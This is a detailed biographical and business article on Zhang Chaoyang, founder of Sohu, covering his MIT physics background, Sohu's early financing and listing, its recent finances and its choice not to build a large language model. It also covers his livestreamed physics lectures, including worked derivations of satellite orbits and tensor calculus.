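# Zhang Chaoyang: physicist, founder of Sohu and livestream physics lecturer

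## From physics student to internet founder, 1986 to 2000

Zhang Chaoyang (张朝阳, born in Xi'an in 1964), known in English as Charles Zhang, is a Chinese internet entrepreneur who trained as a physicist. In 1996 he founded what is now Sohu, a Beijing company that runs a news site, a video service and online games. Its shares have traded on Nasdaq since July 2000, and he is still its chairman and chief executive. Since November 2021 he has also taught physics in regular livestreams, where he has made most of his public remarks about artificial intelligence.

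### What the MIT doctorate covers

Zhang has a physics PhD from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which people usually mention when they introduce him. He now lectures on a good deal of physics that his doctorate did not cover.

Zhang took a physics degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing in 1986 and left for the United States the same year. According to Chinese biographies, including the company biography on the financial site 10jqka, he went on a "Tsung-Dao Lee scholarship". This refers to CUSPEA, the China-U.S. Physics Examination and Application, a programme that the Nobel laureate Tsung-Dao Lee started and that ran from 1979 to 1989. American physics departments then had no good way to judge Chinese applicants. China's universities were still recovering from the Cultural Revolution, their transcripts and recommendation letters meant little to readers abroad, and nobody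 could sit the Graduate Record Examination, the usual American entrance test, in China. CUSPEA instead used a single examination in English, which covered roughly the same material as the written papers that American departments set their own doctoral students. Departments in the United States and Canada then picked from the candidates.

The department that admitted a student also paid for the student, as physics departments generally do with doctoral students. MIT therefore funded Zhang, while Lee provided the examination and the route to admission. China Daily's *Charles Zhang* (2011), a short biography credited to Wikipedia, is misleading in saying that Zhang received a full scholarship from Lee.

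Zhang finished the doctorate at the end of 1993. Company biographies give the field broadly as "experimental physics". At a November 2026 livestream for the fifth anniversary of his lectures, he more specifically described his doctoral research as experimental condensed matter physics (Zhang Nan, 2026, *张朝阳谈直播物理课5年*, China Science Daily). Condensed matter physicists study solids and liquids, in which enormous numbers of closely packed atoms interact, and try to explain properties such as magnetism and electrical conduction. Experimentalists in the field prepare samples and measure how they respond to cold, light, pressure or a magnetic field.

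At the same event he said that he had never studied general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a student. He said he had learned everything he now teaches in the past few years, though viewers assume he has remembered it all since his doctorate at MIT. The admission is unusually candid and goes against his own interest, which is a reason to believe it.

The biographies contain very little about his research, and none gives a thesis title, a supervisor or a paper. According to the Chinese version of the company biography, he stayed on at MIT as a postdoctoral researcher. The English version leaves this out and mentions only an administrative job. The World Economic Forum's *Charles C. Y. Zhang*, a one-paragraph career timeline, puts the start of that job in 1993. Since he had left MIT by November 1995, any postdoctoral research lasted less than two years and probably overlapped with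 office work. The evidence supports calling him a trained physicist, but not a physicist with a research career.

### From MIT to Beijing

In the administrative job, he was MIT's liaison officer with China, though sources differ on the title. The World Economic Forum's timeline lists him as a communications officer, the online directory China Vitae as liaison officer for the whole Asia-Pacific region, and Time's *A Wily Fox Puts China Online*, a profile from about a year after Sohu's launch, as a consultant to MIT's president. The job took him back to China on visits, one of which led him to leave the United States.

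Zhang told the South China Morning Post that in July 1995 he met a vice-principal of Peking University whose confidence and pride he had not seen in Chinese students in America, and that he resolved that day to go home as soon as he could (O'Neill, *Mark O'Neill finds out what turned an MIT graduate into a hi-tech pioneer*). With Time he talked about business instead. China had practically no internet connections in 1995, people waited months for a home telephone line, and he saw a "virtual void". The two accounts are compatible, but both are Zhang's own, given to journalists after his decision had worked out.

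Before starting his own company, Zhang joined Internet Securities Inc. (ISI), an American firm that sold business information about emerging markets online. He joined in November 1995 and went to Beijing to set up its China operation. The job clearly shaped his first plans. According to China Daily's *Charles Zhang, a confident man of action* (2005), a reprint of a profile from 2000, he early on hoped to build a website offering American firms business information about China, which is close to what ISI already did.

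### The first $225,000

Zhang incorporated Internet Technologies China (ITC) in the American state of Delaware in August 1996. On 3 August he bought 9.1 million shares in it for $8,208, or less than a tenth of a cent each. (These numbers allow for two later stock splits, which turned every original share into thirteen.)

The outside money arrived in five payments over the next eight months. On 11 October 1996 Edward Roberts, a professor at MIT's Sloan School of Management who had co-founded several technology companies, paid $75,000 for 975,000 shares. Brant Binder, an investor whom most accounts omit, made the same purchase that day. Nicholas Negroponte, the director of MIT's Media Lab, bought the same number of shares for the same total, but paid in instalments of $20,000 in November, $50,000 in February 1997 and $5,000 in April.

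The three investments totalled $225,000. Time's profile gives the same total but dates all of it to 1997, although $170,000 came in 1996. In return, the investors received convertible preferred shares, which rank ahead of ordinary shares if a company fails and can be exchanged for ordinary shares if it does well. Once Negroponte had paid his last instalment, Zhang owned about 76 percent of ITC and each of the three investors about 8 percent. At the price they paid, the company was worth roughly $925,000.

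In his CV, published by MIT Sloan (2023), Roberts listed himself as "Co-Founder and Director" of Sohu from 1996 to 2017, but the company has always called Zhang the founder and Roberts a director. Roberts's claim has some basis, since he was among the first investors and joined the board in September 1996, a month after the incorporation. But Zhang set up the company, held three quarters of it and ran it day to day in Beijing. Calling Zhang the founder and Roberts an early investor and director therefore fits the facts better than calling them equal co-founders.

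### From a list of links to a portal

ITC began by designing homepages for Chinese companies. Its own website, which opened in January 1997, was little more than a list of links to other Chinese sites, and few people used it. The company took in $78,000 that year and lost $160,000. By December it had $63,000 of its shareholders' money left.

A trip to the United States in May 1997 led Zhang to change direction. He visited the internet provider AOL and met Jerry Yang, a co-founder of Yahoo. Yahoo had also started as a list of links, but its list was huge and carefully sorted, and the site had become one of the most visited in the world. Zhang decided to build the Chinese equivalent. He first called it Sohoo, in homage to Yahoo, but soon changed the name to Sohu, which means "search fox" in Chinese.

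Sohu launched on 25 February 1998, according to the company, and Time also dates the launch to that month. China Daily's 2005 profile dates it to October 1997 and says this made Zhang the first to launch a Chinese-language search engine, ahead of Yahoo. ITC was still building the service during 1997, so October may refer to an early version, but February is better supported. ITC changed its legal name to Sohu.com Inc. in September 1999.

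Writers of the time called Sohu a directory, a search engine or a portal more or less at will, though these are different things.

- A directory is a catalogue that people make by hand. Editors look at websites and file each one under a heading, such as sport or banking, and the user clicks down through the headings.
- A search engine relies on software. A program follows links from page to page, stores the words it finds in an index, and ranks the matching pages when somebody types a query.
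- A portal is a website that gathers news, links, search and other services on one starting page, in the hope that visitors will stay there and see advertisements.

Sohu started as mostly a directory with a search box attached. It employed a group of people to classify websites, and by May 2000 their catalogue had more than 270,000 entries. By then Sohu had also grown into a portal, with twelve channels of news and other material, chat rooms, a trial shopping service and free e-mail for over three million registered users. This fits Zhang's own chronology, in which China's "portal years" ran from 1997 to 2002 and its search engine age began in 2003. He gave these dates in a lecture in San Diego, which the blog China Focus reported in *Charles Zhang regales IR/PS with Battle Stories from China's Internet Wars*.

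Time and O'Neill both reported that Sohu had about 600,000 page views a day around the end of its first year. In June 2000 the daily average was over 16 million. But rivals were growing too, and Sohu fell from first place to second in official surveys of Chinese internet use in July 1999, and to third six months later.

Sohu's revenue was small despite the fame. Its audited revenue for 1998 was $472,000, although the 2005 China Daily profile says it reported $1 million. Of the audited total, $175,000 came from advertising sold to a subsidiary of the chipmaker Intel, which was also a Sohu shareholder. In 1999 Sohu had revenue of $1.6 million and lost $3.4 million.

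### Four rounds of investment, and no mergers

With losses like these, Sohu depended on investors before its listing, but accounts of how it raised money conflict. The company biography describes four rounds of financing, whereas according to the Wikipedia text that China Daily carried in 2011, Zhang raised capital through mergers with four other Chinese internet companies.

The share sales settle the matter. Sohu sold preferred shares in four series, A to D, before it sold any to the public.

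| Round | Date | Main buyers | Sum raised | Price per share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | October 1996 to April 1997 | Roberts, Binder, Negroponte | $225,000 | $0.08 |
| Series B | March and August 1998 | Intel, Kummell Investments, Dow Jones | $2.1 million | $0.40 |
| Series C | October 1999 | Kummell Investments, with smaller sums from the first three investors | $7.0 million | $1.81 |
| Series D | January and February 2000 | Affiliates of Pacific Century CyberWorks and Legend; Hikari Tsushin | $30.0 million | $14.84 |
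| Public offering | July 2000 | Public investors | $59.8 million | $13.00 |

The buyers paid cash for these shares, apart from a $1.5 million loan that Kummell, an investment company with Hong Kong connections, converted into Series C shares. None of the transactions was a merger. Sohu did buy the youth website ChinaRen, but in September 2000, after the listing. A merger would also have been an odd way to raise cash, since merging with another start-up mostly brings in staff, users and expenses. The claim about mergers is most likely a mistranslation of *sici rongzi*, "four fundraisings", in the Chinese biography.

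The other common claim about the money is that ITC was China's first internet company backed by venture capital. It appears in the company biography, China Vitae and the 2011 China Daily page. None of them compares ITC with any other company, and the similar wording suggests that the claim has passed from one biography to the next. MIT's *Ed Roberts (1935-2024)*, a profile of the man with the most reason to boast of it, places Sohu only among the earliest.

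Whether the claim holds depends mainly on what counts as venture capital. In the loose sense, it is any money invested in a young company for a share of the ownership. Series A qualifies on that definition, and October 1996 is very early for China. Investors tend to use the term more narrowly, for professionally managed funds and the investment arms of large companies, and they call a private person who backs a start-up an angel investor. Roberts had helped to found venture funds, but he bought his ITC shares in his own name, as did Binder and Negroponte. In the narrow sense, angel investors funded ITC until March 1998, when Intel and others bought the Series B shares. That was two weeks after Sohu's launch and a year and a half after ITC's founding.

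Any Chinese internet company that took a fund's money before March 1998 would therefore have a better claim to being first. The obvious candidate is Sitong Lifang, the Beijing software firm that later became Sina, one of Sohu's main rivals. *网络时代的中国(英文)*, an English-language book on China in the internet age, credits it as the first company in Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district, to truly adopt the Silicon Valley model. Its early success was a program for handling Chinese text on computers, so it is debatable when it became an internet company. ITC's nationality is also debatable, since its parent company was legally American. ITC can safely be called "among the first", but calling it "the first" requires the loose definition, and even then nobody seems to have checked the claim against its competitors.

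### The Nasdaq listing

Sohu's Series D funding round was the result of a stock market bubble. Between October 1999 and January 2000, the price of a Sohu share rose eightfold while the company kept losing money. In February, Sohu applied for a Nasdaq listing, hoping to raise over $86 million.

Sohu was a Delaware corporation, and Chinese law barred foreign companies from owning telecommunications businesses, a category that might include websites with their own content. New rules also required government approval for a listing abroad. To address the ownership restriction, Sohu moved its content operations, with their servers and up to 25 editors, into a separate Chinese company in June 2000. This company, Beijing Sohu, had permission to publish online. Zhang, as a Chinese citizen, owned 80 percent of it, and a Sohu executive, He Jinmei, owned the other 20 percent. The American-owned side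 kept the advertising and the search engine, paid Beijing Sohu a monthly fee for content, and held an option to buy it outright for 2 million yuan (about $242,000) if the law ever allowed. Lawyers call this arrangement a variable interest entity. The listed company controls a business through contracts because it may not own the shares. As a result, a company owned mostly by Zhang personally held the permission to publish, on which the whole website depended.

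By the time the paperwork was ready, the bubble had burst. On 5 July 2000 Sohu still expected to sell its shares at between $16 and $19. On 12 July it settled for $13, less than the Series D investors had paid in the winter. The terms of the preferred shares also had to change, because those shares would have converted automatically into ordinary shares only if the offering price was about $14.84 or more. On the same day Zhang agreed that Sohu would buy at least $6 million of services over three years from Pacific Century CyberWorks, the Hong Kong group whose affiliate had put $20 million into the Series D round.

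The offering of 4.6 million shares raised $59.8 million, or $55.6 million after underwriting fees, and valued Sohu at a little over $400 million. The proceeds were well short of the February target but exceeded all four private rounds combined, and they left the company with about $87 million in cash. Zhang kept about 28 percent of the company. He had bought his stake for $8,208 four years earlier, and it was now worth nearly $117 million on paper.

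## Running Sohu as a listed company, 2000 to 2026

Zhang has been both chairman and chief executive of Sohu since August 1996, so he leads the board that is supposed to supervise him. He is also by far the largest shareholder. He kept the company going through a crash and built two businesses worth far more than the original portal. But Sohu lost the competition for users, first in microblogs and then on mobile phones, and it now depends mainly on an old computer game.

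### How much of Sohu he controls

American rules attributed 44.45 percent of Sohu's shares to Zhang on 20 February 2026, according to Sohu's annual report for 2025. Photon Group, a company registered in the British Virgin Islands, owns nearly all of these shares (42.97 percent of Sohu). Zhang (2026) stated in an ownership filing that March that he is one of Photon's directors and shares the power to vote its Sohu shares with the others. He claims those shares as his own only to the extent of his financial interest in them, so he may personally own less than 44.45 percent of Sohu.

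Each Sohu share carries one vote. Zhang has none of the special shares, with ten or more votes each, that let some technology founders control a company with a small stake. He falls short of a majority, but the next-largest holder, the Nomura asset management group, reported 9.4 percent. If Photon votes with him, Zhang has more than half of the votes at any shareholders' meeting where turnout is below about 88 percent. He can also block anything that requires two-thirds of the votes, such as a voluntary winding-up of the company.

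The board could still dismiss him in theory, since Sohu's officers serve at its discretion. But shareholders elect only three of the six directors each year, so opponents would have to outvote him at two annual meetings in a row to replace most of the board.

After the listing in 2000, Zhang held about 28 percent of Sohu. The company has since bought back many of its own shares, which raises the percentage held by anyone who does not sell. The number of shares outstanding fell from 38.9 million in January 2018 (Sohu, 2018) to 26.1 million at the end of 2025. Zhang's present holding would have been about 29 percent of the 2018 total, so the buybacks can account for nearly all of the rise in his percentage since 2000. The buybacks have continued, and by 5 November 2026 Sohu had spent about $134 million on 10.1 million shares under its current programme, according to *搜狐公布2026年第三季度业绩* (2026),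 a news item from the business outlet 第一财经 (Yicai). The average price was about $13 a share, roughly the same as in the July 2000 public offering.

### The crash and the first profits

Zhang had much less control during the dot-com crash, when he first needed it. Sohu's share price fell below one dollar, the level below which Nasdaq can start to delist a company. At that price Sohu was worth less than $40 million, although it had held about $87 million in cash after the listing. Several directors and investors tried to replace him.

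Zhang has partly attributed his survival to a management style that avoids open confrontation. That may have helped, but his shares probably mattered at least as much, since having more than a quarter of the votes made him much harder to remove than a hired manager. The money from the listing also helped, because a company that must raise cash in a crash usually has to accept the new investors' terms, which can include a new chief executive.

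The recovery came from text messages. Chinese users had begun to pay small sums for news, jokes and ringtones sent to their phones. China Mobile, the largest operator, added the charge to the phone bill and passed most of it to the company that supplied the content. This suited the portals because few Chinese people had credit cards and hardly anyone would pay to read a website. Sohu made its first quarterly profit in the third quarter of 2002.

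Sohu was among the first Chinese internet companies to make a profit, though some biographies wrongly call it the first. Tencent, then known mainly for its QQ messaging service, made a profit of about 10 million yuan in 2001. NetEase, another Nasdaq-listed portal, also became profitable before Sohu, with a small profit in the second quarter of 2002.

### Changyou, Sogou and the microblog

Text messages were a fragile source of income because the phone operators set the terms. Games turned out to be a much better one. In 2007 Sohu's games business released *Tian Long Ba Bu*, an online role-playing game based on a popular novel by Louis Cha, in which large numbers of people play in the same world at once. Players buy game points to spend on virtual items.

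Sohu moved its games business into a separate company, Changyou, and listed it on Nasdaq in April 2009 while keeping a majority of the shares. The original *Tian Long Ba Bu* game still earned $306.9 million in 2025, 18 years after its release, or 53 percent of the Sohu group's revenue.

In 2017 Zhang offered to buy all the shares of Changyou, Sohu's main source of income. The law firm Shearman & Sterling announced in *Shearman Advises Sohu Committee Changyou Zhang* (2017) that it was advising a special committee of Sohu's board on the offer. Sohu needed the committee because Zhang was its chief executive and chaired both Sohu and Changyou, which Sohu majority-owned. The purchase did not go through. In April 2020 Sohu bought all the Changyou shares it did not already own and delisted the company, according to Sohu's *Form 20-F*, its annual report for 2025.

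Sohu launched the search engine Sogou in 2004. Many Chinese users knew Sogou better for its input software, which lets people type Chinese characters by spelling their sounds in Latin letters. In July 2013 Sohu was in talks to sell Sogou to a rival, Qihoo, for about $1.4 billion. The talks failed, and in September Tencent paid $448 million for a minority stake and merged its own search business into Sogou. Sogou listed in New York in 2017. Tencent then bought the rest in a deal that closed on 23 September 2021, and Sohu has had no stake in Sogou since.

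The sale brought in a great deal of cash, but it also took away the part of the group with the most experience in Chinese language software, about fourteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Wang Xiaochuan, who had run Sogou, founded Baichuan in 2023 to build large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. It would be unfair to blame Zhang for not foreseeing this in 2021, but the sale left Sohu with little to build on when other Chinese companies started their own models.

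Sohu's microblog failed. Sina, Sohu's old rival, launched Sina Weibo, a service for short public posts, in 2009, and Sohu followed with Sohu Weibo. Zhang promoted it himself. In March 2011 he posted live photographs from the actress Barbie Hsu's wedding without the couple's consent, although the event was closed to the press, and a public dispute followed. Such publicity could not make up for Sina's head start, because people join a social network when the people they want to follow are already there, so an early lead tends to grow.

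Zhang gradually withdrew from daily management in the late 2000s, spent two years in the United States from 2011, and returned to the company in 2013. He kept both titles throughout, so his thirty years in office include years when he was not running Sohu day to day. The timing was poor because Chinese users were then moving from computers to phones.

### What Sohu earns

Sohu lost money every year from 2018 to 2020. It then reported very large profits in 2021 and 2025, which make its recent record look much better than it is.

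| Period | Revenue | Net profit or loss | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | $1.6 million | −$3.4 million | Last full year before the listing |
| 2021 | $836 million | +$934 million | Mostly the gain on the sale of Sogou |
| 2023 | $601 million | −$30 million | Operating loss of $87 million |
| 2024 | $598 million | −$100 million | Operating loss of $109 million |
| 2025 | $584 million | +$394 million | Operating loss of $94 million, tax benefit of $444 million |
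| Third quarter of 2026 | $133 million | −$15 million | Game revenue down 30 percent on a year earlier |

Nearly nine tenths of Sohu's 2021 profit came in the quarter when the Sogou deal closed. Sohu reported a profit of $21.06 per share on 39.6 million shares for that quarter, or about $834 million, including the gain on the sale. EqualOcean's *Internet News Platform Sohu Recorded USD 79 Mn Profit in 2021* puts the year's profit from the businesses Sohu kept at $79 million on the company's adjusted measure, which excludes items such as share-based pay.

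Sohu's 2025 profit came from taxes that it had set aside and then decided it would not have to pay, rather than from such a sale. The company lost about $50 million before tax, but two tax entries turned this into a profit of $394 million.

The larger one concerned Changyou. A Chinese company that pays dividends to an owner abroad has to withhold part of the money as tax, and Sohu had recorded this tax in advance on Changyou's profits. In the fourth quarter of 2025, Sohu changed its dividend policy for Changyou and cancelled the whole provision of about $285 million, according to its next quarterly results. Presumably it no longer expects to bring those profits out of China. Some of the provision probably dated from 2020, when Sohu added $88 million of the same tax after the Changyou buyout. If so, recording that tax deepened the 2020 loss and cancelling it raised the 2025 profit, though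 neither change reflected how the business was doing.

The other entry, of $199 million, cancelled a tax provision related to the "toll charge", a one-time tax on past foreign profits that the United States introduced in its 2017 tax reform.

Sohu reported an adjusted profit of $234 million for 2025, which excludes the toll charge but still includes the $285 million from Changyou. Without that $285 million, the adjusted result is a loss of about $51 million.

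The operating result, which is revenue minus running costs before interest and tax, is therefore a better guide to Zhang's recent performance. Sohu's operating losses totaled about $290 million from 2023 to 2025. The 2025 loss included a $37 million write-down, caused mainly by a fall in the value of office property that Sohu rents out, but the business lost money even without it.

Sohu's games subsidiary, Changyou, in effect funds the media business that Zhang is known for. In 2025, games brought in 87 percent of revenue at a gross margin of 86 percent, while advertising and related marketing services brought in 10 percent at a gross margin of 11 percent.

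Sohu's game revenue fell to $114 million in the third quarter of 2026, mainly because players were leaving older games and a new version of *Tian Long Ba Bu* released in 2025, according to *搜狐发布2026年Q3财报* (2026), from the technology desk of the Chinese news site iFeng (凤凰网科技). Sohu made a net loss of $15 million, compared with a profit of $9 million a year earlier, and forecast an adjusted loss of $17 million to $27 million for the fourth quarter.

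### The follow feed as a business

On the media side, Zhang plans to build a social network around Sohu Video, where he also gives his physics lectures. It centres on the follow feed, which shows users posts from people they follow. Most large Chinese video apps rely instead on recommendation algorithms, which pick items from the whole platform based on what a user has watched. Zhang said in November 2026 that he does not oppose algorithms but has chosen not to pursue them in designing Sohu's products. He thinks some people will tire of algorithmic feeds and want to get their information from other people.

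He calls this a decades-old belief about the basic nature of the internet. It also makes some commercial sense, because Sohu cannot match the data or engineering budgets of the large video companies and would be foolish to compete with them on recommendations. It can hold events, bring together users who share a hobby such as dance, and sell sponsors a campaign built around the event. Zhang described the feed in these terms when presenting the third-quarter results, which 每经网's *搜狐Q3财报* (2026) carried as a company notice.

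Sohu does not publish separate revenue for the feed, but revenue from the marketing services it is supposed to help fell from $88.7 million in 2023 to $60.0 million in 2025. The number of advertisers on Sohu's own media platforms fell from 1,493 to 819 over the same period. Marketing revenue grew 10 percent to $15 million in the third quarter of 2026, but Sohu expects it to fall 18 to 24 percent in the fourth. In 21st Century Business Herald's *张朝阳再回应搜狐躺平* (2026), Zhang responds that a company is not idle just because its platform does not yet make money.

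The follow feed also has a more basic problem, the same one as Sohu Weibo. Its value to each user depends on who else is there, and most people's friends and favourite performers are already on larger services. Events are a reasonable way to gather its first users, but it is much less clear how Sohu can get from a few lively hobby groups to a network large enough to support the company.

### No large language model of its own

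Sohu has decided not to build a large language model. At the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2026, Zhang said that Sohu had fewer resources because it had missed the mobile internet, and that competition in large models depends on resources. "We can't afford it," he said (Bianews's *张朝阳：我们做不起大模型* (2026)).

Sohu could certainly have paid for a first attempt at a model. At the end of 2025 it held nearly $1.2 billion in cash, deposits and short-term investments, while all of its shares together would be worth only about $340 million at the average price it has paid in its buybacks.

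*登上热搜！张朝阳回应搜狐做不起大模型* (2026), from the technology outlet Leikeji, puts the AI spending of the leading Chinese companies at several billion yuan a year each, with hardly any of them claiming a profit from it. At that rate Sohu's reserves would last a few years at best, and its loss-making operations could not refill them. In 2025 Sohu spent less than $10 million on equipment, property and other long-term assets, and its whole product development budget, including games, was $248 million. Zhang is therefore right that Sohu cannot afford to compete in large AI models, though it has also chosen to spend some of its money on its own shares.

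Sohu uses AI models, including large models from outside providers. According to Leikeji, staff use AI tools to organise the teaching materials for Zhang's physics lectures, create subtitles, and cut the recordings into short clips for distribution. At Changyou, AI generates dialogue for non-player characters and produces scenery and objects in bulk. These uses save labour on Sohu's existing products but don't give it a new AI product to sell.

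Critics say that Sohu is "lying flat", Chinese slang for giving up and doing the minimum. In Leikeji's summary of online comments, some people called Zhang's explanation an excuse for having fallen behind, and argued that a company without its own basic technology would fall further behind once others had built a lead. Others praised him for putting survival first while everyone else rushed into AI models that make no money. Leikeji itself mostly sided with Zhang, but added that Sohu could be badly placed if AI changes what internet products look like.

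Zhang accepts much of the criticism that Sohu is "lying flat" during the AI boom. He attributed Sohu's position to "lucidity and having no choice" in an interview with Guangming Daily, which 凤凰网科技's *张朝阳回应搜狐在AI浪潮中“躺平”* (2026) relayed on 18 November. He said many young people are working on AI day and night, and he has neither the competitive strength nor the money to match them. He would rather make good products in the fields he knows and loves, even if they never lead the market.

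By the end of the month he sounded more satisfied. At a dance gala for the follow feed on 29 November, he said he was glad that Sohu had stayed out in 2022 and felt some fear, looking back, at how much others had since spent on computing power (Bianews). That spending is a good reason for a company of Sohu's size to stay out, but it does not show whether the models will be profitable for companies that can afford them. If Sohu's other shareholders would have preferred to invest in AI, or to receive their share of the $1.2 billion, they would have to cast more than about four fifths of their votes against Zhang to outvote him, assuming that Photon sides with him.

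## The physics livestreams since 2021

Zhang hosts one of the best-known programmes on Sohu Video, "Zhang Chaoyang's Physics Class" (张朝阳的物理课), a livestream in which he stands at a blackboard and derives results line by line, equations included. Most popular science leaves out the equations and relies on comparisons, such as a heavy ball on a rubber sheet to illustrate curved space. Zhang dislikes the vaguer comparisons because he thinks people enjoy the mystery and end up understanding nothing. In September 2026 he told the technology desk of 网易 (NetEase) that he wants to show how the calculation is actually done, and that the beauty of something properly understood is much deeper than its strangeness.

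### English news first

Zhang began by teaching English. On 6 August 2016 he started a livestream in which he reads and explains English-language news. According to Deep News' *What Happens After a Decade of Dedication?*, his first aim was to try out his company's own product. In Yicai's *AI时代，张朝阳还在坚持真人内容* (2026), he said that he was also still somewhat depressed in 2016 and hoped that talking more every day would help. At first he repeated sentences after CNN each morning, and later he turned on a camera and did it for an audience.

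The class has no vocabulary lists or grammar drills. Zhang spends about 40 minutes preparing each session, skimming about a dozen headlines, reading about five articles closely and picking three to explain. By August 2026 he had given more than 2,000 sessions, totaling over 110,000 minutes and drawing more than 52 million views, according to China Business Journal (2026).

He also told Yicai that he had been sick of studying for a long time. Exams had got him into Tsinghua and MIT but had also left him feeling that much of what he had learned had no practical meaning. He says he later regained his trust in theory, and that the English class put this change into practice.

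### How high is a satellite?

The physics series started on 5 November 2021. Zhang says it grew out of a conversation on a snowy mountain, where he wanted to calculate how high satellites fly, including synchronous ones, which match the Earth's rotation. He then decided to study physics again and teach it as he went.

Finding the height of a geostationary satellite is a good first problem because it takes only a few lines of school physics. These satellites stay above one spot on the equator, so a television dish can point at a fixed place in the sky. To do this, a satellite must circle the Earth in exactly the time the Earth takes to turn once, which is possible at only one height.

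Anything moving in a circle needs a steady pull towards the centre. For a satellite of mass m, moving at speed v at a distance r from the Earth's centre, the necessary pull is mv²/r. Gravity supplies GMm/r², where M is the Earth's mass and G is Newton's gravitational constant. *Meteorological Satellite Orbits*, a University of Wisconsin lesson, sets the two equal:

GMm/r² = mv²/r

The satellite's mass cancels, so a heavy satellite and a light one can share the same orbit. In one period T the satellite travels the whole circumference, 2πr, which makes its speed 2πr/T. Substituting this for v and rearranging gives:

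r³ = GMT²/4π²

For the Earth, GM is about 3.986 × 10¹⁴ m³/s², and T is slightly less than 24 hours. An ordinary day runs from one noon to the next, and because the Earth also moves around the Sun, it has to turn a little more than once to bring the Sun back overhead. A full turn relative to the stars, called a sidereal day, takes 86,164 seconds, or about 23 hours and 56 minutes. This gives an r of about 42,164 km. Subtracting the Earth's radius at the equator, 6,378 km, leaves an altitude of about 35,800 km. A satellite guide from the Logistics Cluster, which supports aid organisations, gives 35,786 km. Using 24 hours instead would put the satellite about 77 km too high.

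This calculation treats the Earth as a perfect sphere, but the Earth bulges at the equator. The bulge slowly turns the plane of a tilted orbit. Engineers use this effect for sun-synchronous satellites, an example Zhang has worked through. The plane of such a satellite's orbit turns once a year, which keeps it at nearly the same angle to the Sun.

For his fifth-anniversary lecture, on 8 November 2026, he derived the mathematical tool that physicists use for such corrections. The gravitational potential of a point mass is proportional to 1/d, where d is the distance from it. To find the potential of a whole planet, one has to add up contributions from many points, each at a different d. The Legendre expansion makes this manageable by writing 1/d in terms of distances from the planet's centre:

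1/d = 1/r + (r′/r²)P₁ + (r′²/r³)P₂ + …

Here r is the satellite's distance from the centre, r′ is the distance of one piece of the planet from the centre, and P₁, P₂ and so on are functions of the angle between the directions from the centre to the satellite and to that piece. The first term describes a perfect sphere, and the P₂ term contains most of the effect of the bulge.

The hard part is finding the coefficients. According to 网易's *298期超3万分钟时长 《张朝阳的物理课》直播迎来五周年* (2026), Zhang used boundary conditions to match them, which avoided the usual lengthy mathematics. One can do this along the line where the satellite and the piece of planet lie in the same direction, because d is then r − r′, and 1/(r − r′) is a geometric series whose terms are easy to read off.

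### From satellites to tensors

Some of Zhang's lectures are now at graduate level. On 20 September 2026 he spoke at Beijing Normal University on "the gradient and differentiation of tensors", a topic students usually meet when they start general relativity. He had lectured there in 2024 on how general relativity describes the inside of a star.

A tensor is a quantity whose components change according to a fixed rule when the coordinates change, so that they still describe the same physical thing. General relativity needs tensors because curved spacetime has no single natural set of coordinates. The most important tensor is the metric, which gives the distance between neighbouring points.

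Differentiation is harder in curved spacetime because the directions used for measuring also change from place to place. Physicists correct for this with terms called Christoffel symbols. Zhang derived the version in which the gradient of the metric is zero, and called this property remarkable. It means one can use the metric to convert a tensor from one form to another before or after differentiating and get the same answer.

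When an audience member asked what a scalar is, Zhang answered that it is a number that keeps its value under the change of viewpoint being considered. He gave electric charge density as an example of a number that does not, as Caijing's *张朝阳北师大开讲* (2026) reported.

Suppose a box contains a fixed amount of charge. Special relativity predicts that an observer who sees the box fly past will measure it as shorter than someone travelling with it would. Both measure the same charge, but the first measures a smaller volume and therefore a higher charge density. Because charge density depends on the observer's motion, it cannot be a scalar. Together with the three components of the current density, it forms a four-component vector that changes between observers according to a simple rule.

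Zhang used this to explain magnetism, showing that a force can be magnetic to one observer and electric to another. An electron moves alongside a wire at the same velocity as the electrons flowing inside it. To somebody standing in the laboratory, the wire has no net charge, and the current's magnetic field pulls the electron towards it. To somebody moving with the electron, the electron is at rest, so the magnetic field exerts no force on it. But the wire's positive charges are moving backwards, so the spaces between them shrink and the wire has a net positive charge, which attracts the electron.

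The argument is correct and standard in university courses on electromagnetism. Electrons in ordinary wiring drift at around a tenth of a millimetre per second, so lengths contract by roughly one part in 10²⁵. The resulting force is noticeable only because a wire contains an enormous amount of charge.

Other sessions are more accessible. KrASIA's *Sohu's Charles Zhang rings in 2025 with quantum mechanics* describes a New Year lecture of over three hours in which he moved from sunlight, lithium batteries and radon gas to a derivation of the chemical bond that took nearly an hour and five blackboards. Every June since 2024 he has worked through hard physics questions from China's college entrance exam. About 70 school students came to the 2026 session. According to 凤凰网科技, he reassured them that nobody could solve such problems in the time allowed. He also holds conversations with invited physicists.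 In August 2026 he and Andrea Liu of the University of Pennsylvania discussed topics including why loose grains jam into a solid when they fill about 64 percent of the available space (TMTPost, 2026).

### Sessions, viewers and books

By 8 November 2026 Zhang had given 298 physics sessions, totalling more than 30,000 minutes, "together with" 5.4551 million people. The same wording appears in the NetEase article, which is labelled "advertisement", and in China Science Daily, so the figures almost certainly come from Sohu.

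The sessions average about 100 minutes and have become less frequent. KrASIA counted over 230 by New Year 2025, or roughly three every two weeks. Since then Zhang has given at most 68, or about two every three weeks.

It is less clear what the 5.4551 million figure measures. If it is the number of different people who have ever watched, the audience is very large for lectures of this kind. If it is the total attendance across all sessions, the average audience is about 18,000, and a loyal viewer may be counted hundreds of times. The second reading seems more likely to me, but my only evidence is that the English class's 52 million views average a similar 26,000 or so per session.

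KrASIA also reported that the New Year 2025 lecture alone attracted over 10 million viewers, nearly twice the total later reported for all five years. The two figures cannot be counts of the same thing. The larger one may include replays, short clips or viewers on other platforms.

Zhang has turned the lectures into a series of books. The third volume was out by the end of 2024, and he plans to launch the fourth, on general relativity and differential geometry, in spring 2027. According to 凤凰网科技, the National Library of China holds the series, but this is little evidence of its quality, since Chinese publishers have to send the library copies of what they publish.

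He has also lectured at Tsinghua and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. At the September 2026 lecture, Beijing Normal University's School of Physics and Astronomy named him a "specially appointed science popularisation expert" at an outreach base linked to the Chinese Physical Society (China Science Daily). He received the title for his work with the public, and it is not a research or teaching post.

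### Learning it just before teaching it

Zhang describes his teaching as *xian xue xian mai*, roughly "learn it now, sell it now". He was not trained in much of the physics he covers, and he spends a full day each week on derivations and problems for the class.

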